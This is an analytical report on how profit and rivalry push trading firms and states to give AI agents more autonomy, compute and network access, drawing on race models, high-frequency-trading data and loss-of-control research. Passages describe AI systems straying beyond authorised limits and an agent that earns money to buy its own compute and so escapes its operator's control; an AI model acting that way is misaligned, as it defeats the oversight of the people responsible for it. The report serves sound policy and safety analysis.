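# Economic incentives for high-autonomy deployment of AI in finance and national security

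## What it means to give an AI system autonomy, compute and network access

Deploying an AI system with high autonomy means letting it do real tasks with little or no human approval. Trading firms have a reason to do this because a system that acts faster or more cheaply than a person can earn money the person would miss. Governments have a similar reason, since a system that detects an intruder or an incoming missile sooner may give them an advantage over an enemy. The question is whether these incentives lead firms and governments to give AI systems more authority and resources than they otherwise would, and what happens if they do.

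Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, trading accounts or computer networks. Today's agents usually combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into actions. For example, a language model alone can describe investment strategies, while an agent can place the trades (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

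The argument that incentives produce risky deployment joins three separate claims:

1. *Returns lead to grants.* Profit, or advantage over a rival, leads firms and states to give AI systems more freedom to act, more computing power and wider access to networks.
2. *Grants speed deployment.* Systems with more authority and resources go into use sooner and in more places.
3. *Grants raise risk.* The same authority and resources make serious failures more likely, or make them worse.

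*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, comes closest to arguing that economic incentives will lead to greater AI autonomy and then to loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as a state in which a system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. Stix and colleagues expect that even people who start out careful will relax over time, because "expected economic gain will dictate" that AI systems get more tools, more authority and more sensitive jobs. Competition between rivals adds to the pressure. This is a forecast about more capable future systems. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society would never face a loss-of-control threat,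 but they base this on a theoretical argument and do not quantify the risk.

Any of the three claims could be true even if the others are false. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) offers a reason to think that returns do lead to grants: supervision costs money and takes away part of the independence the buyer wanted from an agent. But a firm could also respond to high profits by buying a bigger forecasting model and leaving every trade to its staff, which would increase the system's compute but not its authority. Granting authority can also slow deployment, because a bank that wants an agent to move money by itself may spend a year on security checks that a chatbot would never need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that agents pose heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. That seems right for a trading error but less obviously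 right for network defence, where an agent that waits for approval also gives the intruder more time.

### The grants, one by one

**Autonomy** is how far a system may act without a person approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make separately from the system's abilities and tools. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has high autonomy, though it can do almost nothing. An agent that has many tools but asks its user before each step has low autonomy. **Delegation** is a firm's or state's decision to let a system take actions that a person took or approved before.

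Not everyone uses "autonomy" this way. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes ordinary trading algorithms as having very little autonomy, because they rigidly execute strategies that someone programmed in advance. By the approval test, the same algorithms have a great deal, since nobody approves each order. Both descriptions are accurate. Trading firms stopped approving individual orders long ago, and with AI agents they can now hand over the choice of strategy too, because, as Stein points out, agents can create new trading strategies as well as execute them.

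**Compute** is processing power. An AI system uses it first in training, when the model is made, and then on every task. For language models, the compute used on tasks is usually measured in **tokens**, the units of text that the model reads or writes (each a short word or a piece of a longer one). A **compute budget** is the processing power, or the money for it, that a system may use for training or for tasks. Training compute mostly affects how good the model is. Compute for tasks affects how long an agent can work on a problem and how many copies can run at once. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a failure in which agents working in parallel exhaust the supply.

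A compute budget also limits how long an agent can run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) observes that today's agents keep running only as long as a human operator provides compute and tools, and that an agent able to earn money and buy its own would escape this limit. A trading agent is an obvious candidate because it is designed to earn money.

**Network access** covers the computer networks, accounts and outside services that a system can reach. **Permissions** cover what it may do with the tools and networks it can reach. Some writers merge the two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, groups tools, permissions and reachable systems under the term "action space". This obscures the difference between access and permission, which matters a lot on a trading desk, where a firm can give a system an exchange's live price feed without giving it the right to send orders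 to that exchange.

### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues sort the same material under three headings. They chose these headings because policymakers can act on them without waiting for researchers to agree on which abilities make a model dangerous.

*Deployment context* is the combination of what a system is for and where it works. The paper counts a context as high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and if complexity or shortage of time would let the malfunction spread before anyone could contain it. An AI system that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps select targets for the same army share an environment, but only the second context is high-stakes. The paper lists critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes areas. It doesn't list trading separately, though it notes that European cybersecurity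 law includes banking and financial market infrastructure among its highly critical sectors.

*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, such as an internet connection, an email server or the ability to run code. *Permissions* are the authorisations to use them. A system needs both to act. It may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post, or it may have permission to post but no way to reach the site. One recommendation is to give a system only the affordances and permissions its task needs.

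Network access fits under affordances, and the compute a system uses while running probably does too. Training compute falls outside the framework because it shapes the model's abilities, which Stix and colleagues deliberately exclude. They treat autonomy as a matter of permissions, observing that a system permitted to run any code has in practice lost its human overseer. That is often true, but an agent can have permission to make payments and still have to ask before each one, so autonomy needs its own heading.

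Two hypothetical agents illustrate how autonomy, compute and network access can be granted separately. One works for a proprietary trading firm, which trades with its own money and keeps the profit. The other protects a government network by looking for intruders and cutting off infected machines. Each row of the table makes one grant large and keeps the others small.

| Large grant | Trading agent | Network-defence agent |
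|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Buys and sells one share without asking, $500 at a time, using a small model | Quarantines suspicious emails without asking and can do nothing else |
| Training compute | Forecasts prices with a model that took thousands of chips to train; a trader places the orders | Ranks alerts with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time); an analyst does the rest |
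| Compute while working | Spends billions of tokens on a stored archive of company filings and writes a memo | Searches copied logs for a week on a machine with no outside connection |
| Network access | Sees live data from forty exchanges and cannot send an order | Sees traffic on every machine in a ministry and cannot change anything |
| Permissions | May trade any product up to $50 million, on one exchange, if a trader confirms each order | Holds administrator rights on one closed network, runs on a cheap model, and needs an officer to confirm each command |

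Spending on compute is therefore poor evidence of how much authority an institution has delegated to AI, or of how safe the deployment is. The firm with the price-forecasting model spends heavily on chips but has not given any machine the right to trade. If the officer in the last row stops checking commands, a model that costs little to run can shut down the network.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

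A *human in the loop* must approve each action, while a *human on the loop* watches and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, adds a third category, *human out of the loop*, for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

A machine's abilities don't determine how much autonomy it is given. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though its operators still make the final decision on each attack. The military is choosing to withhold autonomy here, and the returns from granting it might change that kind of choice.

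Whether a human is in the loop depends on what counts as one action. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, which roughly matches a human in the loop, covers weapons that engage a "specific target group" selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks. The operator approves once, and the weapon may strike several times. Similarly, a trader may approve the purchase of a million shares and leave software to split it into thousands of small orders. The trader is in the loop for the decision to buy, but not for the individual orders.

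Official language can further blur how much autonomy a system has. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a human operator has always been in the loop. The department's own summary of the directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's updated *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the wording is due to change.

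Researchers on civilian agents use a finer scale. Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, so despite the name, an approver does far less than approve each action. An observer comes closest to a human on the loop.

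Human oversight of an AI agent helps only if people can react in time. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that people can effectively oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help, especially after an irreversible action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that having people approve every action doesn't work either once agents carry out long chains of steps. It recommends requiring human decisions at selected points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing that requirement as the agent proves reliable. The worry behind the three-link claim is that agents will be given autonomy because of the returns they bring rather than their demonstrated reliability.

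### Who pays and who gains

A proprietary trading firm can check whether delegating to an AI agent is profitable by comparing what it spent on chips, tokens and salaries with what the agent made or lost. The owners keep the gains and bear most of the losses, but if the agent helps set off a crash, other investors lose money too. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. The firm's gains can also come from the people on the other side of its trades. In latency arbitrage, for example, a firm profits by reacting to public price news a fraction of a second before others, and its gain comes largely from slower traders.

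A state has no figure for what it gains from such a system. Taxpayers fund the system and the budget may show what it costs, but officials can only estimate the advantage it gives them over a rival. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI promises a "decision advantage at every echelon of command", which has no unit of measurement. The real test would be a war, which the state may be buying the system to avoid. Contractors get paid whether or not the estimate was right, and a weapon's failure can harm soldiers and civilians who had no part in the decision.

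Finance and national security are worth studying together because in both, seconds can decide the outcome, rivals face the same choice at the same time, and a single decision can cause large losses. Firms keep their strategies secret and states keep their defences secret, so outsiders see little of what either has delegated. But a firm can notice within days that an agent is unprofitable, while a state may keep a useless one for years without finding out. The harm also differs, since a bad strike kills people, whereas the money lost on a bad trade can in principle be repaid.

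### Kinds of evidence

Economic models can show why profit or rivalry would lead to delegation to AI under stated assumptions, but they can't show that it actually did. Company accounts and market data record returns and spending on compute, but rarely what a system is allowed to do. State budgets and contracts rarely record this either, and they don't include a profit figure. When a supplier refuses to sell for some purpose, as in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, the buyer's reaction gives some idea of how much it values being free to use the system for that purpose.

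Surveys and usage records come closest to measuring how much autonomy, compute and network access AI systems are given. Experiments can vary one of these while holding the others fixed, but they usually rely on pretend money or simulated weapons. Accident reports can help show how these grants affect risk, but a count of accidents means little without knowing how many similar systems ran without one. A new law or exchange rule can change the incentive to delegate while the technology stays the same, so a later change in behaviour gives some evidence of that incentive's effect.

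## Why profit and rivalry can lead to delegation

Economists and political scientists have modeled decisions like this one, where someone can gain by moving faster or with less supervision while others bear part of the risk. Most of these models are relevant to the claim that returns lead to grants of autonomy. Two of the best known don't include accidents, so they can't support conclusions about risk.

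### A firm deciding alone

Take a firm with no competitors that cares only about its own expected profit. It will delegate to an AI agent if

> yearly gain > yearly probability of an accident × the part of the loss that the firm bears

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm earns an extra $50 million a year by letting an AI agent trade without approval, but each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that costs society, including the firm, $10 billion. The firm can lose only $1 billion before it is bankrupt, and its owners don't have to cover the rest. Its expected cost is therefore $10 million a year, so it delegates and gains $40 million a year on average. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, so society loses $50 million a year on average, even after counting the firm's extra earnings.

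That difference is the externality. With these figures, the firm would keep delegating until the accident probability reached 5% a year, even though delegation would be a net loss for society above 0.5%. The firm also has no financial reason to care whether the accident costs $10 billion or $100 billion, because its own loss is capped at $1 billion. The example counts the whole $50 million as a benefit to society, which would overstate the benefit if the agent earned the money by latency arbitrage.

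Firms also have a financial incentive to make their systems reliable, but it is too weak for rare accidents whose losses would far exceed the firm's worth. Suppose better testing would halve the probability of such an accident, from 1% to 0.5%, saving the firm $5 million a year and society $50 million. The firm will buy the testing for $4 million but not for $6 million, although society would still benefit if it cost $40 million. The incentive is strong enough for everyday faults, such as an agent losing the firm's own money by buying the wrong share, because the firm bears the whole loss.

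Liability can make the firm bear the losses its decision causes. If a court would make the firm pay the full $10 billion, its expected cost rises to $100 million, and it keeps having traders approve orders. But a firm with $1 billion can't pay $10 billion, so liability works here only if the firm has insurance or extra capital.

This model's weak point is the accident probability. Nobody has a long enough record of AI agents running trading accounts to tell 1% from 0.1%, and at 0.1% the expected cost to society falls to $10 million and delegation is good for everybody. The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A trader who switches off the approvals may collect a bonus in the good years and lose only a job in the bad one, so the trader's losses are capped far below the firm's. Finally, firms can usually delegate in part. A firm that lets the agent trade freely up to a limit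 might keep most of the $50 million and remove most of the danger.

### Adding a competitor

Now suppose two trading firms compete for the same trades. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, after subtracting its own expected accident costs. The figures are again invented.

| | Firm B keeps approvals | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps approvals** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 90 |
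| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 90, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

A earns more by delegating whether B keeps approvals (90 against 60) or delegates (40 against 20). B is in the same position, so both delegate and each earns 40, though each would have earned 60 if both had kept approvals. They share the same trades as before, but each now pays for the system and risks an accident. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

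Whether a firm gains by delegating depends on the payoffs in the table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. On that view, the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. The paper objects that racers overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers, and make their opponents more likely to race. Applied to the table, this objection implies that the two 40s, the payoffs when both firms delegate, are too high. If they are lowered to 10, because two unsupervised agents can trigger harmful reactions in each other, a firm whose competitor has already delegated does better to hold back (20 against 10). Each firm would like to be the only one delegating, and its choice depends on what it expects the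 other to do.

A race often depends on rivals believing they are in one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice, which suggests that restraint can spread as well as recklessness, though people in a laboratory game do not have to answer to shareholders or soldiers.

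Rivalry and the externality are different problems, though they usually occur together. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy in which developers must finish a fixed number of steps. Following safety procedures takes extra resources and slows developers down. The risk of skipping the procedures falls only on those who skip them, so the basic version has no externality. Letting the damage spread to other players doesn't change the paper's results, which suggests that developers skip the procedures mainly for the speed advantage. If so, making firms pay for their accidents would help less than the single-firm example implies.

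In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how profit and rivalry affect companies that develop frontier models. In the model, three labs divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. More capability research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A single rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

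Removing the contest for the prize while leaving the externality in place closes over 90% of that gap in risk, but the contest's share depends on which of the two is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, and only 44% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because the other labs slow only part of the way.

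I would be wrong to treat these percentages as measurements, and Gan doesn't.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so the share attributed to the contest is whatever the other motives don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. The model also concerns how fast labs develop AI, and a lab could develop AI quickly while giving it very little authority, or slowly while giving it a lot.

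### The race for trading speed

Finance has a more precise model of rivalry. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why trading firms pay so much to react slightly sooner. In 2010, for example, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was soon obsolete, according to *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023), a lecture that also sets out the model.

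The model has one security whose true value everyone can read from a public signal. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index comes close to this, because its price should move with that of a futures contract on the same index. Investors with no special information arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one unit. One of *N* equally fast trading firms posts quotes, offering to buy slightly below the true value and sell slightly above it. The firm earns a margin *h*, half the gap between the two prices, each time an investor trades.

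With no secret information and no risk, competition ought to drive *h* down to zero. It doesn't, for the following reason.

1. The public signal jumps by an amount *J* that is larger than *h*. The posted quotes are now out of date.
2. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel them. At the same moment, the other *N* − 1 firms send orders to trade at the old price, which Budish calls "sniping".
3. The exchange processes messages one at a time. Since all the firms are equally fast, the quoting firm gets there first only once in *N* tries. The rest of the time it loses *J* − *h*.
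4. Any firm can choose between quoting and sniping, so in equilibrium the two must pay equally well. The quoting firm earns the investors' money minus (*N* − 1)/*N* of the sniping losses. A sniper earns 1/*N* of those losses. When these are equal, *N* cancels out and leaves the equilibrium condition:

> λᵢ × *h* = λⱼ × Pr(*J* > *h*) × E(*J* − *h* | *J* > *h*)

Here λᵢ is the rate at which investors arrive and λⱼ is the rate at which the public signal jumps. Pr(*J* > *h*) is the fraction of jumps large enough to snipe, and the last term is the average profit from sniping one of them. The left side is what investors pay through the quoting firm's margin, and the right side is the total profit available from sniping. If firms can enter the market freely and speed costs each of them *c*, they keep entering until the *N* firms in the market spend all of that profit on speed, which gives λᵢ × *h*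 = *N* × *c*.

For example, suppose 900 investors arrive each day and the signal jumps 100 times, always by 10 cents. Then *h* settles at 1 cent, because 900 × 1 cent and 100 × (10 − 1) cents both equal $9. If speed costs each firm $1 a day, nine firms enter and together spend the whole $9 on it.

The equilibrium condition does not include speed. If all nine firms double their speed, each still wins one race in nine, and the prize is still $9, because the prize depends only on how often investors trade and on how often and how far prices jump. If the price of speed falls to 50 cents a day, eighteen firms compete and together still spend $9. This is why Budish describes the profits from these races as looking like a "constant" that the arms race doesn't compete away. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) cites an estimate that the prize is worth $5 billion a year in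 global equities markets.

No person can approve a cancellation within a few milliseconds. A firm that requires human approval loses every race, so to compete it must let a machine send and cancel orders and give it a very fast connection to the exchange. Of the models here, this one provides the most convincing argument that profit leads firms to delegate authority to machines.

However, the economic model covers only a narrow kind of delegation, in which the machine needs authority to send orders but not to choose a strategy. A large language model that takes seconds to answer would be useless in a race measured in microseconds. If trading firms give language-model agents more discretion, they must expect to profit from something other than latency arbitrage, such as cheaper research or better judgement. The economic model also leaves out accidents. The harm it describes is wasteful spending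 on cables and chips, which investors end up paying for.

Economists have also questioned whether speed is as wasteful as the 2015 model implies. That model leaves out investors who know something the market doesn't. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, include them, so a quoting firm can lose money to informed investors as well as to snipers. Without informed investors, they reach the same conclusion as Budish and colleagues, who want exchanges to replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. When informed investors are present, the balance between the two risks depends on how the market works. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2021), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find that faster trading within such auctions can help investors because it attracts more snipers, who compete with one another.

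Exchanges also have an interest in the race. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) presents a model in which competition keeps trading fees low, but exchanges still profit from selling speed, and these profits help the inefficient design survive. An exchange that sells fast connections therefore has a reason to favor a market in which every firm must delegate to machines.

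### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

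Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the winner. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

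The arithmetic is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won once in *n* times anyway, and in those cases it now runs extra risk, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

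> *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The following table applies all three formulas to *μ* = 1 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
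|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams increases the risk, and in this case so does having more teams. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases it. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second-place team, and a small lead forces it to cut corners.

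Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

If "safety" means how many actions a person must approve, the model becomes a model of delegation. It fits states better than trading firms. Maximum enmity makes little sense for a trading firm, because missing a trade is much better than going bankrupt, but it makes more sense for a government that expects a hostile rival to use victory against it.

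The model's most disputable assumption is that precautions only ever slow a team down. A commenter on the *ai arms race* page of LessWrong, a discussion forum, wrote that developers have reason to be safe in at least some respects because an unsafe system won't be effective in the real world. The model can partly account for this. If caution only slightly reduces a team's chances of winning the race, that is the same as a high *μ*, and two completely hostile teams who know neither team's capability take full precautions once *μ* reaches 2. The objection is therefore about the size of *μ*, which probably varies by task. Skipping review helps an agent that cancels stale quotes much more than one that writes investment memos.

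The result about information is also in doubt. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results may differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Firms that keep watching each other can reward restraint only if they can see it.

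### Why states might delegate

A state has no profit to maximise, but it can still fear falling behind. Political scientists call it a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so that they respond and everyone ends up worse off. This can happen even when no state wants a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same premise, that states with no authority above them build up their strength because they need to protect themselves, even if they don't desire dominance.

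Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to check a target and an incoming missile takes 60 seconds to arrive. The officer has time to decide whether to fire. If a rival fields a missile that arrives in 15 seconds, it will hit before the officer finishes checking, so the state lets its defences fire automatically. Those defences could react to a training flight or a false signal before anyone can telephone, which gives the rival a reason to automate its own response. If it does, both states will have given up time in which people could have corrected a mistake.

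In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examines this pressure through two features of lethal autonomous weapons, their potential to speed up operations and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. Faster operations appeal to states that fear losing a fight at machine speed, but the loss of control puts off the commanders who would have to use the weapons.

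Commanders' wish for control is a serious reason to doubt that rivalry makes delegation inevitable. A weapon that may fire on its own side is worse for a commander than a slow one. By the logic of the single-firm example, the military has good reason to test carefully and keep people involved, because it bears most of the loss from friendly fire. It bears a much smaller share of the loss if an automatic response starts a war, because much of that loss falls on civilians in both countries. Armed forces are therefore likely to be more careful about battlefield accidents than about escalation.

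Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security. He expects complex, opaque and new military technologies to cause accidents and unforeseen effects, and the armed forces that build them to sometimes lose control of them. Superiority may deter an enemy from attacking, but it doesn't prevent these accidents. This is a good argument against delegating to AI simply to stay ahead. Governments might do so anyway, particularly if officials can see a rival's progress but not their own accident risk.

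*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that, in the extreme case, officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The paper also predicts that a race would leave less time for safety research, make cooperation on it harder and encourage secrecy. Its claim about officials is a prediction of how they would reason about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. An official deciding whether to automate a network's defences faces far smaller risks from either choice.

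Hendrycks and colleagues agree that racing for AI dominance endangers every state. A state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others, and one that keeps control may have its rivals at its mercy. They are more hopeful, however, because the threat of sabotage reduces what a state can gain from racing. Rivals lose in either case, so they have a reason to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, through cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. The paper calls this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends transparency into data centres to help keep it stable.

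This kind of deterrence seems poorly suited to delegation, even if it works for superintelligence. A rival may be able to spot a huge data centre, but it can't easily tell when an air defence unit has stopped asking its officer for permission to fire, since the missiles, radar and computers all look the same. Hendrycks and colleagues also call AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into command and control, increasingly essential for military strength. A state could act on that view, avoid any bid for dominance, and still delegate more every year because it suspects its rivals of doing so.

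If each side wrongly suspects that the other has taken people out of the loop, both may do so, making their suspicions true. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A state could give its rival less reason to automate by showing that its officers still approve each strike, but this is hard to show for the same reason that it is hard to detect that they have stopped.

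### When deployment pays for more deployment

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a prize that can grow, unlike the fixed prize in the models so far. It examines when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would become permanent.

The model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in AI quality, deployment, and the hardware available to run AI. These gaps reinforce one another. Better AI makes wider deployment worthwhile, and wider deployment produces experience and data that improve the AI. Deployment also brings in income that buys more hardware, which allows more deployment. Two forces counteract this feedback: the follower can copy the leader's technology, and investment takes time to adjust.

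Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran simulations across thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment let the follower catch up. In the rest, the feedback passes a critical threshold, and even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer close it. The report measures how often the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is enough to produce this kind of dominance, but Sytsma finds that reinvested income and lessons from deployment can produce it without one.

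When a lead in AI funds its own expansion, the chips in a compute budget are worth more than the income they earn today. Such a lead also gives a state a reason to deploy systems widely and early, since unused systems produce neither income nor experience.

The link to autonomy is less direct and depends mostly on the assumption, in Sytsma's main model, that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour. A system that has to wait for a person's approval still needs that person, so the model more or less assumes delegation. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that dominance is still possible when AI and people are imperfect substitutes.

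It is also doubtful that trading works this way. In Budish and colleagues' model of the speed race, new firms keep entering until total spending on speed equals the whole prize, so the winners have no extra profit to reinvest. For its gains to compound, a firm needs something that competitors can't quickly copy or buy, such as private data, scarce chips or a secret strategy. Some trading firms may have these. A firm's best strategies may also stop working once it puts too much money into them, a limit that national economies don't face in the same form.

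The RAND results on timing are the most relevant to risk. A follower that acts while the gap is small does far better than one that waits, and intervention generally achieves little once an intelligence explosion is under way. A government that believed this would have a reason to deploy systems before it finished testing them. The model can't be used to estimate the harm from that haste, because it assumes that AGI can be deployed reliably and leaves out misuse, misaligned systems and loss of control.

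## What trading firms earn and what they spend on compute

Until a few years ago, nobody had a good estimate of how much trading firms earn in total from being faster than their rivals, because the records that exchanges publish leave out the firms that tried to make the same trade but were too slow.

### What a few microseconds are worth

An exchange's public record lists the quotes that firms post or withdraw and the trades they make. If ten firms try to buy at an out-of-date price and one succeeds, the record shows only the successful trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the messages that pass between firms and the exchange, including the exchange's refusals. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to get these messages from the London Stock Exchange.

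Suppose a firm offers shares at 100 pence and public news makes them worth 101. Two rivals send orders to buy at 100, and the firm sends a message to cancel its offer. One rival's order arrives first and gets the shares. The exchange tells the other rival that its order has expired and the quoting firm that it was too late to cancel. Those two refusals show there was a race. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same quote at nearly the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. A trader acting on private information wouldn't usually leave this pattern, because nobody else would be trying to trade on or cancel the same quote at that instant.

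The study's sample contains about 2.2 billion messages and covers the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies, on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and these races made up 22% of trading volume in those shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average margin was 79 microseconds, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the study. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

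A typical race is worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade is losing money one second later, but firms race so often that the profits add up. Six firms account for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so a firm that loses one race usually wins many others. In these races, the six did about 80% of the sniping, while other participants had posted 58% of the sniped quotes. On balance, money moves from other participants to the six.

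Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure assumes that profits from latency arbitrage scale with trading volume and volatility in roughly the same way elsewhere as they did in London. It also depends on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous. With windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure excludes futures, government bonds, currencies and options, where similar arbitrage takes place.

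The data are now eleven years old. The study also estimates $7 billion for 2020, but it does so by applying the 2015 relationships to a year of unusually heavy trading, not by measuring new races. More recent evidence on speed comes mostly from the firms themselves. Spoken Goods' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI*, a summary of an interview about one of the large high-speed firms, reports that the competitive edge has moved from shorter cables to smarter decisions at a given speed. That is plausible, but a firm that wants to hire AI researchers would probably say so whether or not it was true.

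The London messages are about as strong as evidence gets for the claim that returns lead firms to grant machines authority. Only a machine that trades without approval can win these races, so the study shows roughly what that narrow kind of authority is worth. The study also estimates that latency arbitrage costs investors about $5 on every $100,000 traded, and that a market design that removed it would cut the cost of trading by 17%. These figures cover a small harm to other investors and don't measure the risk of crashes.

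Speed races also appear to be a small part of what trading firms earn. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) cites an analysis by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, which put the combined 2025 revenue of non-bank trading firms at $114 billion, up 45% in a year. Five billion dollars is about 4% of that, and $11.4 billion, the top of the range for 2020, is 10%. These comparisons are rough because they mix different years and set a figure for stocks against revenue from every market.

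### From speed to prediction

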